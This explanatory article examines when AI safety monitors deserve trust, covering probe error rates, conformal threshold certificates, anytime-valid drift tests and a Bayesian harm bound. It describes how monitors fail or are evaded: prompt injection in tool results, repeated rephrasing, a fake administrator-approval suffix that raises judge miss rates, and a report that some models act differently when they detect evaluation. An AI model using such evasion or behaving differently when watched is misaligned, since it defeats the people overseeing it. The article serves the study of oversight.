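# When to Trust a Mathematically Grounded AI Safety Monitor: Theoretical Guarantees and Empirical Evidence

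## What a safety monitor is and what trusting it means

A safety monitor is a procedure that scores an AI system's behaviour or internal state and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers run monitors beside deployed language models to catch people who want help with, for example, a cyberattack, and beside AI agents (models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line) to catch harmful actions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that Google DeepMind has put into the public versions of its Gemini models. OpenAI treats monitoring its models' written reasoning as an important part of its safety strategy, according to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

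Some monitors have mathematical support, such as a theorem that bounds how often the monitor errs or an argument that its score should track harm. A guarantee here is a proved statement about a monitor that holds if stated assumptions hold. How much reliance a guarantee justifies depends on what the monitor does, how its errors add up, and what people use it for.

### From a reading to an alarm

The simplest monitors read the user's request and the model's reply. If the model is an agent, a monitor can also read its actions, such as the commands it runs. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. A monitor can also read the model's activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) on the way to its output. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025)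 found that monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that read only actions and final outputs. How well a monitor does also depends on the agent, since some models' reasoning is harder to follow.

One common design hands the transcript to a second language model with instructions to judge it. This can come close to doubling the cost of running the system if the second model is about as capable as the one it watches. An activation probe is much cheaper. It is a small classifier that reads activations the deployed model has computed anyway. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested takes the activation vector $x_j$ of each token at one layer in the middle of the model, multiplies it by a learned weight vector $w$, averages over all $n$ tokens, adds a constant $b$, and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1:

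$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\right)$$

The alarm goes off when $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Training determines $w$ and $b$, but developers choose $\tau$ based on how serious they consider each kind of error. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimise a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question 2. A team more worried about missed attacks would weight them more heavily and get a different monitor from the same probe.

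### Error rates when harm is rare

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions and 100 of them are harmful. Its monitor flags 95% of the harmful sessions (its recall) and misses the other 5% (its miss rate). It also flags 1% of the harmless sessions (its false-alarm rate).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

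Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real, even though both of the monitor's error rates sound respectable. Perfect recall would barely help, because only 100 of 10,099 alarms would then be real, still under 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of sessions correctly, compared with 99.0% for this one.

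*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this arithmetic to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. It assumed a site with a million log records a day, 20 of them from real intrusions. Even if the software detected every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. Studies of plant operators also suggested to Axelsson that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. Once they do, the recall measured in a test no longer shows how many intrusions they will act on.

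Researchers often report AUROC, a single number that needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC can badly mislead someone who has to pick a threshold. Suppose 5% of the company's harmless sessions (perhaps authorised security tests) score above every harmful session, and the rest score below every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.95, but at a threshold that flags at most 1% of harmless sessions, the monitor catches none of the harmful ones.

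*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result. Gao planted malicious instructions in the tool results that a small open-weight agent received, and trained probes to predict whether the agent would carry them out. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.922 at ranking individual attempts. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent complied at least once. Gao calls the test too small because a standard fixed beforehand required 40 such cases. Still, if the cases were independent, a probe with a true recall of only 10% would miss all 38 less than 2% of the time.

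The rates in the example are per session, but a monitor may score each of the many steps in an agent session. With 20 steps, a 1% false-alarm rate per step and independent errors, about 18% of harmless sessions would set off at least one alarm. That is about 182,000 harmless sessions flagged instead of 9,999.

All of these rates depend on the population of cases as well as the monitor, and that population can change. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build a monitor and the cases it is later used on. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed among whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The averaging probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88%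 of long ones. If the company's monitor missed attacks at the averaging probe's long-prompt rate, it would catch about one of the hundred harmful sessions. The company might not notice this from the alarm log, because the averaging probe's false-alarm rate on long harmless prompts was an unremarkable 0.5%. The team later built probes that use the highest-scoring short window of text, and the one they selected missed only 3.03% of long attacks, even though it was not trained on long prompts.

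### Three claims behind one guarantee

Statisticians know how to set a threshold from a sample of labelled harmless cases so that, with high confidence, the false-alarm rate on new cases stays under a chosen cap. The proof assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the sample. When a vendor then announces that a monitor provably keeps false alarms below 1%, and buyers conclude that it makes them safer, they have run three separate claims together:

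- the theorem is valid;
- its assumptions hold for this model and these users;
- the monitor lowers harm in use.

A careful reader can check with pen and paper whether the theorem is valid, but won't learn anything about a particular model by doing so. The long dispute over proof-based AI safety is mostly about the assumptions.

Gao's experiment shows how a monitor's guarantee can fail when the theorem behind it is valid but one of its assumptions doesn't hold. The thresholds carried a standard certificate, at 95% confidence, that the false alarm rate would be at most 10%. On the test cases, the main activation probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75, or 18.7%, and two other monitors reached 20.0%. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.17%. The distribution had almost certainly changed,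 even though Gao had frozen the code and the thresholds in advance.

Whether a monitor reduces harm also depends on what happens after the alarm. If the company ends every flagged session, it interrupts about 105 harmless sessions for each harmful one it stops. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage for a monitor that predicts task failure. They trained a critic model to predict when an agent was about to fail, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When the critic predicted failure, they undid the agent's last step or added a caution to it. One agent's success rate on a question-answering benchmark fell by about 26 percentage points, while another agent's barely changed.

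Their explanation is a piece of bookkeeping. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without help, $r$ the share of those that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of would-be successes that it derails. The success rate then changes by

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d.$$

In a pilot on a simulated household robot, the agent failed about 89% of its tasks, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, so the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points. The best statistically significant gain in the full run was 2.8 points. With the same $r$ and $d$ but a failure rate of 50%, the formula gives a loss of 22 points. The same calculation applies to misuse, although misuse differs from task failure, and $p$ is far smaller for a harm monitor than for any of these agents (0.01% in the company's case). A harm monitor is therefore worth using only if preventing one harm outweighs spoiling a great many sessions.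 That will often be true, but it is a judgement about how bad the harms and disruptions are, which a theorem about error rates cannot settle.

The monitor must also catch harm that nothing else would have stopped. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tests 38 ways of reading harm from activations on 15 models and finds no advantage over the models' own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. If the company's model already refuses 95 of the 100 harmful requests and the monitor flags the same 95, the monitor has 95% recall but prevents no additional harm.

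### Trust for a stated use

Facing a similar problem, the FDA, the US drug regulator, defines an AI model's credibility as trust in its performance for a particular context of use, in draft guidance on AI models in drug applications. It asks for more evidence when the risk is higher. According to a summary of the draft by DiMe, a digital-medicine society, risk combines the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence with the consequences of a wrong decision. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, is likewise made for a specified use.

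The usefulness of the company's monitor depends on how it is used. It works well for selecting sessions for human review, because reviewers read 10,094 transcripts instead of a million, and each is about 94 times more likely to be harmful than a session picked at random. At five minutes each, the reading takes about 840 hours, which a large company can afford. The monitor might also pass the sessions it flags to a second, more expensive monitor with the same error rates. If the two made errors independently, both would flag about 90 harmful sessions and 100 harmless ones. Their errors probably would not be independent, since if one classifier mistakes a security lecture for an attack, the other may well do the same.

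The same monitor is much weaker as the only barrier between users and serious harm. Five harmful sessions get through, assuming each person tries only once. Someone who can rephrase and retry, with an independent 5% chance of getting past the monitor each time, has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. Whether the monitor works therefore depends on what it is used for.

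### Why a plausible mechanism is not enough

A monitor's mathematics often amounts to a good reason to expect it to work. A well-known case from medicine shows how such a reason can fail. A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which can degenerate into a fatal rhythm, so doctors expected drugs that suppress the extra beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this against placebo, randomising only patients in whom one of the drugs had already suppressed the extra beats. In 1989 the investigators announced that they had stopped two arms, encainide and flecainide, because too many treated patients were dying. In the final analysis, as NEJM Journal Watch reports it, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died after a mean of 10 months, against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

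The drugs suppressed the extra beats but did not reduce deaths, and measuring heartbeats more carefully could not have revealed this. Monitors are also judged by intermediate measures. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that a model can score well on every leading indicator of the quality of its reasoning text and still evade monitors, so it uses the monitor's detection rate as the final measure. However, a detection rate still does not measure how much harm the monitor prevents.

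Scholars disagree about how much CAST shows, and *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* sets out both sides. Howick uses the case to argue that statistical evidence is better than reasoning from mechanisms. Holman replies that drug companies' money had distorted the evidence, and that the case is too compromised to support such a general ranking. Holman's objection seems fair, but it doesn't vindicate the drugs. It also raises a concern about AI, where the companies that build the monitors also publish much of the evidence about them.

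### What tests leave out

CAST was limited to patients who had survived a heart attack. Guidelines later extended its warning to related drugs and other forms of structural heart disease, and *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a 2025 review, argues that they did so without relevant data. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* concludes that the excess deaths in CAST do not carry over to patients whose irregular rhythm starts above the ventricles, citing similar six-year survival in 236 such patients on flecainide and 154 in a comparison group. A non-randomised comparison of that size could easily miss a moderate excess of deaths. To judge which other patients and drugs the trial's result applies to, doctors still need a theory of why the drugs killed (the 2025 review points to scarred heart muscle with a poor blood supply).

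Tests of monitors have the same gap, because a test set contains only the situations that somebody thought to build. OpenAI cautions that results on its own test suite may not generalise to misbehaviour in real use. Unlike heart patients, some models can now tell an evaluation from real deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Without an explanation of why a monitor works, high recall on test cases is weak evidence about how it will perform on untested kinds of cases.

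Theory can sometimes predict failures that tests miss. The averaging probe divides by $n$, the number of tokens, so a harmful request of 100 tokens gets a tenth of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only one nine-thousandth in a prompt of 900,000. This gave good reason to expect trouble with long prompts before any were tested, and tests on short prompts could not have revealed the problem. The attention probe is harder to predict because its formula allows it to put nearly all the weight on the few harmful tokens, but doesn't determine whether it will find them in a long prompt. The test on long prompts showed that it usually did not.

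## Statistical guarantees on a monitor's error rate

Conformal calibration is a common way to attach a guarantee to a monitor without analysing its formula. It treats the monitor as a black box that scores each case, and uses a calibration set of labelled cases to choose a threshold with a proved limit on the miss rate. The proof holds even for a useless monitor, although such a monitor will have to flag nearly everything to stay within the limit.

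### From ranks to a threshold

Suppose a developer has $n$ harmful calibration cases and wants the probability of missing a new harmful case to be at most $\alpha$. The alarm goes off when a score reaches the threshold $\tau$. The developer then takes these steps:

1. Score the $n$ cases and sort the scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$.
2. Compute $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$, the whole part of $\alpha(n+1)$.
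3. Set $\tau = s_{(k)}$, the $k$-th smallest score.

The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed source meet this condition. If no two scores are equal, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the new case exactly when its score is below $s_{(k)}$, which happens when it takes one of the lowest $k$ places. Therefore

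$$P(\text{miss}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Ties do no damage, because a case that ties with the threshold sets off the alarm.

With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, $\alpha(n+1)$ is exactly 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new harmful case falls below it with probability 5/100.

The procedure gives no threshold when $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$, because $k$ is then 0. Even setting the threshold at the lowest calibration score would allow a miss probability of $1/(n+1)$, which is above $\alpha$, so the developer has to flag everything. Certifying a miss rate of 0.1% therefore takes at least 999 harmful examples. With exactly 999, the lowest-scoring example sets the threshold, and one mislabelled or unusual example could lower it enough to flag most harmless traffic. The proof doesn't limit false alarms. Calibrating on harmless examples caps false alarms instead of misses, but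 one threshold generally can't meet both caps unless the monitor separates harmful from harmless cases well.

### What the average leaves out

The 5% is an average over everything random in the procedure, including which 99 cases the developer happened to collect. Once the threshold is fixed, the monitor has one true miss rate, and this may be higher than 5%. For independent cases without ties, the true miss rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. In the example it exceeds 5% for about 44% of possible calibration sets and 10% for about 2.5% of them. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the true miss rate is at most 5% has to use the second-lowest of the 99 scores instead of the fifth-lowest. The stricter promise also takes more data. These are the smallest numbers of harmful examples that allow any threshold short of flagging everything:

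| Target miss rate | Guarantee on average | 95% confidence in the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The guarantee also applies to the average miss rate across kinds of harm. Suppose 90% of harmful requests concern cyberattacks and the monitor misses 2% of them, while the other 10% concern biological weapons and it misses 32%. The overall miss rate is 5%, which meets a certified limit of 5%. A developer can calibrate the monitor separately for each kind of harm, but then needs enough examples of each.

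Distribution shift is a more serious problem, since real attackers have no reason to copy the benchmarks and staged attacks that often supply the harmful calibration cases. If 30% of real harms are of a new kind that the monitor misses 60% of the time, a certified 5% becomes

$$0.7 \times 5\% + 0.3 \times 60\% = 21.5\%.$$

There is a general bound on this kind of damage. Let $P$ be the distribution of harmful cases in calibration and $Q$ the distribution in use, and let $d(P,Q)$ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. "The score falls below $\tau$" is such an event. If the new case is independent of the calibration set, it follows that

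$$P(\text{miss}) \le \alpha + d(P,Q).$$

In the example, $d(P,Q)$ is at most 30%, so the miss rate can't exceed 35%. Such a bound is reassuring if the change is known to be small, but estimating $d(P,Q)$ requires a good sample of real harms, and a developer who had one could calibrate the monitor on it instead.

### Certificates for agents

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this threshold rule to AI agents. A gate scores every tool call the agent proposes, such as sending an email or moving money, and blocks the call if the score reaches the threshold. An agent that takes up to $H$ steps has up to $H$ chances to do harm. Ray therefore calibrates the miss rate at each step to $\delta/H$, so the chances of a miss add up to at most $\delta$ over the episode.

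Dividing by $H$ greatly increases the number of examples needed. Keeping unsafe episodes below 5% over 20 steps requires a miss rate of 0.25% per step, which takes at least 399 examples of violations. Ray also proves a version that calibrates on whole episodes and scores each one by its least suspicious violation. This version needs only 19 episodes for the same target, but the calibration episodes must be exchangeable with those in deployment.

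Ray tried the calibration on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails and other data that an agent reads. Twenty-three judges (language models that score text for risk) rated 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attacker goals, which counted as violations. Ray split the items in half 500 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. At a target miss rate of 5%, all 23 gates blocked everything, because the calibration half had at most 18 violations and the target requires 19, as calculated above.

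At a target of 10%, the threshold is the lowest score among the 17 or 18 violations. With Google's Gemma-2-9B as the judge, the gate missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of ordinary tasks. Across 23 judges and four targets, 24 of the 92 combinations blocked everything, and only 26 had an upper confidence limit on the miss rate within the target. The benchmark is probably part of the problem, because the judges saw only short instructions and some attackers' goals look harmless unless one knows who wrote them. A better test set might allow much better thresholds, but it would still need enough violations.

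Ray's list of threats to validity includes this shortage of labelled violations, drift in the agent's state during an episode, sensitivity to the wording of the judge's prompt, unrepresentative benchmarks, and a change in how common violations are. The last threat, on its own, should not matter here, because the certified miss rate concerns only violations.

Blocking can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran a small agent through 949 attacked episodes without a gate, and attackers succeeded in 45. With a gate that used a 3-billion-parameter judge, they succeeded in 4, but the gate blocked 78% of all tool calls and the agent's task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a paired rerun of 389 episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With a lighter gate, the corresponding counts were 29 and 22. If a blocked agent tries something else, some of the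 cases the gate has to judge arise only because of the gate, so calibration cases collected without it may not be exchangeable with them.

Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate as proof of such feedback. This seems too strong, because the ungated agent's total on these episodes fell from 45 to 38 between two runs, so chance may account for some of the differences. The gates also used fixed thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, so these runs do not test the certificate.

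The certificate does not cover attackers who tailor their text to the judge, either. Ray appended 16 tokens claiming an administrator's approval to each of the 35 attackers' goals. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, including Gemma-2-9B, whose rate rose from 22.9% to 80.0%. Ray proves that a developer can allow for such attacks by calibrating to $\delta/H - \eta$, where $\eta$ is the most that any permitted rewording could add to the miss rate. But testing particular rewordings gives only a lower bound on $\eta$, and Ray lists a method for verifying an upper bound as an open problem.

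### Certificates for a judge's instructions

Setting a threshold requires a score, but many judge models return only "block" or "allow". In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) certify the judge's prompt instead. Their simpler method, CPS, writes 20 candidate prompts using training data. It then counts the attacks each prompt misses on a separate certification set and computes an upper confidence limit on that prompt's true miss rate. It picks the prompt that lets through the most harmless traffic among those whose limit is within the target.

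Choosing among 20 prompts raises the chance that one that misses too many attacks will pass by luck. If every prompt's miss rate were just above the limit and each had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass 88% of the time. CPS therefore divides the permitted failure probability by 20. To certify a miss rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence, a single prompt would have to catch 22 attacks out of 22. With 20 candidates, each has to catch 51 out of 51, or miss a few among a larger number.

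CPS can fail because none of its candidates is good enough. The second method, CRISP, uses the certification results to write better prompts. This would normally invalidate the certificate, because the prompts would gradually adapt to the particular attacks in the certification set. CRISP therefore restricts how much information from that set reaches the prompt search. When the certification data support the limit computed from training data, the search receives only that limit. Otherwise, it receives a rounded figure and uses up part of a fixed allowance. The search stops when the allowance runs out.

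Jawad and colleagues tested both methods on prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions meant to take over a model. They used two judges, two datasets and target miss rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, for 12 settings in all. CPS certified a prompt in 8 settings and CRISP in all 12. Every certified prompt's miss rate stayed within the target on the test data.

The loss in usability depends heavily on the target. With GPT-4o mini as the judge on one of the datasets, CRISP's prompt for the 10% target missed 2% of attacks and let through 58% of harmless cases. Its prompt for the 30% target missed 20% of attacks and let through 86% of harmless cases. The original prompt let through 90% of harmless cases but missed 60% of attacks.

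These results are good evidence that the procedures work as proved, but weaker evidence about deployment. The test cases came from a random split of the same datasets, so the sampling assumption was bound to hold. Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate the certificate. Even the strictest target allows one attack in ten to get through.

The certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts, but Jawad and colleagues tested them. They let an attacker try up to 100 variants of each attack and counted the attack as successful if any variant got past the monitor. With CRISP's prompt for the 10% target, the monitor missed at most 7% of attacks, compared with 80% for a prompt from an ordinary optimiser. The result is encouraging for this one kind of attack, but the theorem does not explain it.

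### Testing the assumptions continuously

A team can keep testing whether a guarantee's assumptions still hold. With an ordinary statistical test, though, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each day of testing, as it does with each step of an agent session. If each daily test had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the days were independent, about 79% of 30-day periods would contain at least one. Anytime-valid tests avoid this by keeping the probability of ever raising a false alarm below $\alpha$, however long the test runs and however often someone checks the result.

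The tests treat evidence as the winnings of an imaginary bettor, who starts with wealth $W_0 = 1$ and bets against a null hypothesis, such as "the assumptions still hold". Each observation multiplies the wealth by a factor $e_i$. The bettor may choose the factors freely using past observations, as long as they are never negative and the next one has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the null hypothesis is true. After $t$ observations,

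$$W_t = e_1 e_2 \cdots e_t.$$

If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect to get richer. Ville's inequality makes this precise:

$$P\left(W_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at some time } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

Suppose the bettor stops on reaching $1/\alpha$. If the probability of reaching it were greater than $\alpha$, the expected wealth would be greater than 1, which the rule on bets makes impossible. A test with $\alpha = 5\%$ therefore raises its alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

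*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses such bets to check the model of the environment on which a safety proof depends. In its running example, an agent moves along a line of cells, and the model puts the chance that a move to the right succeeds between 65% and 85%. One bet multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip. It is permitted because its expected multiplier under the model is at most $0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995$. Suppose an unmodelled wind raises the chance of success to 95%. The wealth then grows at a long-run rate of about 4.6% per move, so it takes roughly 67 moves to the right to reach 20. This result is evidence that the model is wrong, but not necessarily that the agent is in danger, since here the agent succeeds more often than the model predicts.

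Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test a condition inside the safety argument itself. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of a system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average as the system runs. If all this is true, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of $B$. When developers learn $B$ from data, the condition on its average may fail in use. Cao and colleagues therefore multiply the bettor's wealth by

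$$e_{t+1} = 1 + \lambda_t\,(B_{t+1} - B_t),$$

where $\lambda_t \ge 0$ sets the size of the bet and must be small enough to keep the factor from going negative. Persistent rises in $B$ build up wealth. As Cao and colleagues point out, an alarm means that the data no longer support the certificate, and does not directly predict that the system will become unsafe.

The same method could check a certified miss rate. Suppose a company finds some harmful sessions through random audits and looks up whether its monitor flagged them. To test the claim that the true miss rate is at most 5%, it could multiply the wealth by 4 for each miss and by 0.84 for each catch. If the claim is true, the expected multiplier is at most 0.998. If the real miss rate has risen to 21.5%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 19 harmful sessions. But if only 100 sessions per million are harmful, an auditor would have to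 read about 190,000 random sessions to find 19. Sessions found through the monitor's own alarms can't be used, because all of them are catches.

Ville's inequality limits only false alarms. A bettor who never bets keeps a wealth of 1 forever, which satisfies the theorem but detects nothing. How quickly a test detects a real problem depends on the bets, so detection speed needs separate evidence.

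### Detecting and repairing a shift

Because labelled examples of harm are scarce, it is more practical to monitor the scores of all traffic, without labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this on four classifiers that score prompts for harm. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, then switched to 300 prompts from one of five altered collections, including paraphrased harmful requests and known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The detector compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raised an alarm if the two distributions differed enough.

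The detector gave a valid detection in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), meaning that it raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching harmless stream. It also raised an alarm in each of the other 106 runs, so those failures were false alarms, not missed shifts. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

These results overstate the detector's performance because the switch was sudden and complete, and it mostly replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones. The experiment therefore measured how well the detector catches a sudden, large increase in harmful prompts. Leong acknowledges that it did not measure whether the classifiers had become less accurate. In a simulation with one classifier, the same detector caught 80% of shifts only once altered prompts made up 20% of traffic. The most sensitive detectors reached that rate at 4%. Harmful sessions make up 0.01%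 of the company's traffic, so even if every attacker switched to a new method, the overall distribution of scores would change by at most 0.01%, which no detector of this kind would detect.

Harmless changes in the input can easily cause false alarms. When Leong mixed ordinary prompts with code, creative writing and longer conversations, the detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold using representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

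Leong also tried a betting test that compares each new score with 500 fixed reference scores. It raised false alarms on at most 1% of harmless streams for each classifier. Leong presents this rate as an empirical finding and does not prove that the bets remain fair when every bet reuses the same reference scores. Leong drew the harmless streams at random from those 500 scores, so the experiment included no new harmless traffic.

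After an alarm, a team might try to repair the guarantee by reweighting, which gives calibration cases that resemble the new traffic more weight in choosing the threshold. This can restore a conformal guarantee if the weights are exact and the shift is of a suitable kind. Leong estimated the weights by training a simple classifier on the safety classifier's activations to distinguish old traffic from new. The target was 90% coverage, meaning that the set of labels the procedure outputs should include the true label in 90% of cases.

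For three of the four classifiers, reweighting restored at most 10 percentage points of coverage on any of the three shifts tested. On paraphrased harmful requests, Llama Guard's coverage had fallen from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting raised it only to 19%. Reweighting raised the fourth classifier's coverage from 39.5% to 78.5% on the same requests.

The estimation had failed without any visible error. The activations contained between 768 and 4,096 numbers per prompt, and Leong had only a few hundred prompts, so the classifier could separate old traffic from new perfectly. Every calibration case then looked equally unlike the new traffic and got the same minimum weight, which meant hardly any reweighting. Compressing the activations to 32 numbers raised Llama Guard's coverage on the jailbreak shift from 55.5% to 88.5%. Leong did not measure the effect of compression on the other shifts.

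The experiment was a hard case for reweighting because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all counted as harmful. But a deployed monitor could face a similar problem. Reweighting can only adjust the weight of cases already in the calibration set. If the set has no examples of a new kind of harm, the team has to collect and label some before it can certify a miss rate again.

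## Guarantees from a world model or a formal rule

A conformal certificate needs labelled examples of harm, and developers have few or none for the kinds of harm that worry them most. They can instead use a model of how actions lead to harm or a rule that names the forbidden actions. A proof can then cover cases that nobody has labelled, but how well it protects against harm depends on how well the model or rule captures that harm.

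### A harm bound from competing theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a monitor that blocks an AI system's action when it might be too risky, even though the true risk is unknown. The paper considers a set of competing theories of the world and assumes that one is correct. If most of the theories underestimate a danger, averaging their forecasts can hide it. The most pessimistic forecast can't understate the risk, because it is at least as high as the correct theory's forecast.

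Each theory assigns probabilities to what the system might observe and to whether an action causes harm. The system gives every theory a prior weight, then uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards theories that predicted its observations well. For each proposed action, the monitor takes these steps:

1. Sort the theories by current weight, heaviest first.
2. Keep each theory whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all heavier theories.
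3. Find the highest probability of harm that any kept theory gives the action.
4. Block the action if this probability exceeds a limit $C$.

Suppose four theories have weights of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and assign probabilities of harm of 1%, 4%, 60% and 90%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the monitor keeps the first two, and its estimate is 4%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it also keeps the third, and the estimate rises to 60%. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it keeps all four, and the estimate is 90%. If the limit is 5%, the monitor with $\alpha = 0.1$ would allow the action, even though the weighted average probability of harm is 8.4%.

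The guarantee is Proposition 4.5 of the paper. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, with prior weight $P(\tau^*) > 0$, and let $K_\alpha$ be the set of kept theories. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every action,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in K_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau).$$

When the observations come from the true theory, the reciprocal of that theory's weight does not rise on average, like the imaginary bettor's wealth in the anytime-valid tests. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight is therefore at most $\delta$. If it never does, it stays above $\alpha$, and since the combined weight in step 2 is at most 1, the monitor always keeps the true theory. The maximum is then at least as high as the true theory's forecast.

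This bound has two advantages over a conformal certificate. It does not need exchangeability, so it still holds when the agent's choices change what the agent encounters, and it covers all steps at once without dividing $\delta$ among them. But the developer must have included the true theory on the list, and must know a lower limit on that theory's prior weight to choose $\alpha$.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations from a fixed source, using the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. That theory's forecast is eventually at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem does not specify how many observations this takes.

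### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the monitors on a bandit game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten arms. Each arm had ten binary features that the agent could see, and a hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted toward the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of those features it had, and random noise was added to each reward. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the agent died. Otherwise the episode lasted until the agent had taken 25 steps or the monitor rejected all ten arms. The agent started with equal weight on all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible hidden vectors, so the true theory was always among those it considered.

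For a guarantee with $\delta = 5\%$, $\alpha$ must be below $0.05/1{,}024$, or about 0.00005. In tests over 10,000 episodes, Bengio and colleagues found that the monitor rejected almost all actions when $\alpha$ was near 0, so there were few deaths but little reward.

This is because all the vectors have equal weight before the first reward, so any $\alpha$ below about 0.001 keeps all 1,024 of them. One is the vector of all ones, which makes every arm as dangerous as it can be. The team set the explosion threshold at the expected average reward of the best arm, which is about 4.1. For an arm with five features, the all-ones vector puts the chance of an explosion at about 81%, while the average over all vectors is about 14%. With a limit of 10%, the monitor would accept only arms with two features or fewer, which is about one arm in 18. In roughly 57% of episodes, it would reject all ten arms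 before the agent's first move.

A larger $\alpha$ allows more actions but loses the guarantee, because the proposition requires $\alpha$ below 0.001 even when $\delta$ is close to 1. With $\alpha$ near 1, the monitor rarely rejected an action and the agent often died. With middling values, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a monitor that used the plain weighted average. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the new monitor at settings where the agent could make progress.

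In a further 10,000 episodes without blocking, the monitor's estimate was at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem requires. But a monitor with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was 50%. Its overestimates came from less dangerous actions, so the good overall rate was misleading about the more dangerous ones.

Even when the limit $C$ keeps the risk at each step low, the total risk can be high. Bengio and colleagues tested a monitor that was given the true theory, which a real monitor would not have, and its agent still died often at a limit of 10%. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying. To keep that chance below 5%, the limit would have to be about 0.2% per step.

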